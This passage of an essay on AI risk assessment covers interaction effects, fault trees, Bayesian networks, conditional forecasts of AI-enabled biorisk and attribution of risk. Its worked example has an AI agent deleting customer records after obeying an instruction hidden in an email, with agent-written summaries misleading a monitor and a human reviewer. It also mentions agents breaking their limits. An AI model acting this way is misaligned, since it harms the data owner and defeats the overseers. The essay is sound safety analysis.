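Measuring how much one factor changes the effect of another requires a factorial design with many runs in each cell. Suppose N runs are split evenly among the four combinations of factors A and B, each present or absent, and individual results have standard deviation σ. The estimated average effect of A is the difference between the mean result with A and the mean result without it, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 2σ/√N. The estimated interaction is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when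 B is absent. Each of those two effects uses only half the runs, and the standard error of their difference is 4σ/√N.

Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times the sample. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) argues that interactions are often half as large as the average effect, which requires 16 times the sample. The next table adds a reversal to the post's three examples.

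| Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Average effect | Interaction | Sample for the interaction, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| −10 | 50 | 20 | 60 | Less than half |

The third row is the jointly required pattern, so the interactions that matter most for safety also take the fewest runs to detect. In the invented table at the start, the risk is 1% in three cells and 40% in the fourth. At those rates, 20 runs of each combination would produce about eight harms in the fourth cell and probably no more than one in the other three combined.

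Small interactions are harder to detect. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

Larger combinations take more runs to measure because they occur less often. If an experimenter sets 12 factors at random, as Järviniemi and colleagues did at the UK AI Security Institute, every run helps to estimate the effect of every pair. But if each factor is on in half the runs, any given set of five factors is on together in only about 3% of them.

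### Fault trees and shared causes

Nobody can run a catastrophe 80 times, but developers can often test the parts of a system and work out the rest. Engineers do this with a fault tree, which connects causes by "and" and "or". Take an AI agent that might delete a company's customer records. Three things must happen:

1. The agent issues the command, either because it misunderstands its task or because it obeys an instruction hidden in an email.
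2. An automatic monitor misses the command.
3. The employee who reviews commands approves it.

The tree has two minimal dangerous sets, or minimal cut sets. Each combines the failure of both safeguards with one reason for issuing the command, either a misunderstanding or a hidden instruction. Suppose each reason has a 1% chance of arising in a given month and each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If all four events are independent, the command comes in 1.99% of months and both safeguards fail 1% of the time, so the monthly risk is about 0.02%.

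Now suppose that the monitor and the employee both rely on a summary written by the agent, that 5% of these summaries are misleading enough to fool both, and that each safeguard still fails 10% of the time when tested separately. Misleading summaries then cause about half of each safeguard's failures. Both safeguards fail together 5.3% of the time instead of 1%, and the monthly risk is about 0.1%. Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal this increase.

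The shared cause also changes what the company should fix. Without it, halving the monitor's failure rate would halve the risk. With it, halving the monitor's own failures lowers the risk by only 2.5%, while halving the number of misleading summaries lowers it by 47%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes the extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincide. Even a cause that disabled all ten only 1% of the time would make the risk a hundred million times higher than in the independent case. The paper tentatively concludes that the seven alignment techniques it reviews share many ways of failing. One is a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which could disable several safeguards at once because some techniques may work only up to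 a certain capability level. Tests on today's models might not reveal this.

An ordinary fault tree can't represent a reversal, because it assumes an extra failure never makes a system safer. It also includes only the causes somebody thought of. The summary in this example would be easy to leave out, because it isn't a safeguard.

### Tables that somebody has to fill in

A Bayesian network can represent a reversal. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. If takeoff speed and alignment quality both have arrows to "catastrophe", the table for catastrophe has four rows, which can hold any of the patterns in the invented tables. An arrow from takeoff speed to the number of developers would show that takeoff speed affects how many developers there are. The network therefore shows causal links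 between factors as arrows, separately from interactions, which appear in the tables.

The tables are hard to fill in because a catastrophe with 12 direct causes needs one with 4,096 rows. Adding intermediate steps can greatly reduce this number. Suppose the 12 factors are split into four groups of three, and each group affects one intermediate condition, such as "the AI seeks power" or "nobody notices in time". The network then needs four tables of eight rows and one of 16, or 48 rows in all. This reduction depends on the factors affecting the outcome only through those four conditions.

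Another shortcut, the noisy-OR rule, uses only the separate effect of each cause and treats the causes as independent routes to harm. It needs about a dozen numbers, but it assumes there are no jointly required factors, the most worrying kind of interaction. In the invented table for that pattern, neither factor alone changes the 1% risk, so the rule would predict 1% for both together instead of 40%.

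The numbers in some of the rows can come from experiments. Ying and colleagues, for example, measured how often agents break their limits when the rules are in their notes and when they are not. Takeoff speed can't be measured this way, so its numbers have to come from people's judgement.

### Forecasts for conditions nobody can test

In conditional forecasting, people estimate a risk separately under each stated condition instead of giving one overall number. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological risks from AI in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asking 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the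 experts' median estimates.

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The last two rows imply an interaction. If AI can give this much help, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If it can't, the risk is presumably no higher than the overall 0.3%, so the safeguards could lower it by at most 0.3 points. The interaction between AI capability and the safeguards is therefore at least 0.55 points, although this estimate is rough because it is calculated from medians.

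Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This made the overall estimate of 0.3% obsolete almost immediately, but readers could still use the conditional estimate of 1.5%.

A conditional forecast can also combine several factors in one condition. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped more science graduates both make a pathogen and plan an attack. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. One would also need an estimate for each capability alone to learn whether both are required.

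How far such numbers can be trusted depends partly on how consistent they are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the three main tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Forecasters with strong records came closest, with median forecasts of 16% and 8%, while virologists gave 40% and 30%.

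For the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The answers about future trials were closer together in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so some may have moved towards the group.

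The forecasters agreed more on what would raise the risk than on how large it was. Every group estimated a higher risk when novices did better in a hypothetical future trial. The median estimate was 0.7% if AI raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if half of them succeeded. So a panel may be more useful for judging whether a combination is worse than its parts than for judging how likely a catastrophe is.

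For takeoff speed, number of developers and alignment quality, a forecaster would have to estimate the risk in each of eight cells and the probability of each cell. Together these estimates imply an overall risk, which can be checked against the forecaster's direct estimate of it. For example, someone who gives the four risks in the jointly required table and thinks the four cells are equally likely is committed to an overall risk of 10.75%. If they had earlier said 3%, at least one of their estimates has to change.

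Each question should specify all three factors. A forecaster asked only about "fast takeoff" may also imagine a world with few developers, and the answer will then mix the effects of both. The panel also needs a shared definition of "fast", such as the number of months between two named capabilities. Nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe in time to use the result, so the best available check on the forecasters is their record on nearer questions, such as how the laboratory trial will turn out.

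### Credit that adds up to more than 100%

Once assessors have a number for each cell, they usually want to know how much of the risk each factor causes. When factors interact, these shares needn't add up to 100%. The next table starts from the cell where both factors are present and shows how much of the harm removing each one alone would prevent. Its last row uses the 1979 figures for lung cancer deaths among smokers exposed to asbestos.

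| | Removing the first factor | Removing the second factor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly required (fast takeoff, poor alignment) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 195% |
| Either suffices (fast takeoff, poor alignment) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Lung cancer (smoking, asbestos) | 90% | 80% | 170% |

In the first row, removing either factor cuts the risk from 40% to 1%, so each removal deserves nearly full credit, even though the two credits total more than 100%. A funder who divided 100% between alignment research and slowing the takeoff would give each half the credit, and so undervalue both by about half. Averaging over the order of removal, as Gan does for the causes of racing, produces the same equal split. This may be a fair way to share out blame, but it doesn't measure how much one remedy alone would reduce the risk.

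If the remedies were certain to work, the funder could buy just the cheaper one. Suppose instead that each has an independent 50% chance of removing its factor completely. When both factors are required, the first remedy lowers the expected risk from 40% to 20.5%, and adding the second lowers it to 10.75%. The second remedy reduces the risk by half as much as the first because it serves mainly as a backup.

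When either factor alone is enough to cause harm, the order is reversed, and the second remedy helps more than the first. The first lowers the expected risk only from 42% to 41%, while adding the second lowers it to 30.75%. A funder who tried only the first would see almost no benefit and might give up before trying the second.

### Will a search always find something frightening?

If all 220 triples examined were harmless, about 11 would still look dangerous by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, as would about three of the 66 pairs formed from the same factors. Researchers can exploit this, deliberately or not. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* mentions a study claiming that the link between the size of men's arms and their political attitudes depended on their parents' socioeconomic status. In such studies, an interaction gives researchers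 a result to report when the main effect fails to appear.

Experimenters can identify most false alarms by rerunning the suspicious combinations. Of 11 false alarms among the triples, an average of about 0.5 would be flagged again. Wan and Wang reran every combined failure they had found in the two Qwen models. About 90% failed again, compared with 0.3% to 0.6% of matched tests that had passed the first time, so chance can't account for most of the combined failures.

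The objection is stronger against scenarios, because nobody can rerun them and a writer can keep adding conditions until disaster follows. But five independent conditions with a 10% chance each will all occur together only once in 100,000 times. An assessor should estimate how likely the combination is as well as how bad it would be, and should look for anything that could produce several of the conditions at once, such as a race between developers. It also helps to record the combinations that proved harmless. Zhou and colleagues' finding that 3.1% of random pairs of agent skills did harm is informative because the total includes the harmless pairs.

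A few prohibitions can rule out many dangerous combinations. Suppose an agent reads ten sources of untrusted text, has access to ten stores of private data, and can send messages out through one channel. That makes 100 dangerous combinations of a source, a store and the channel, and closing the channel removes them all.
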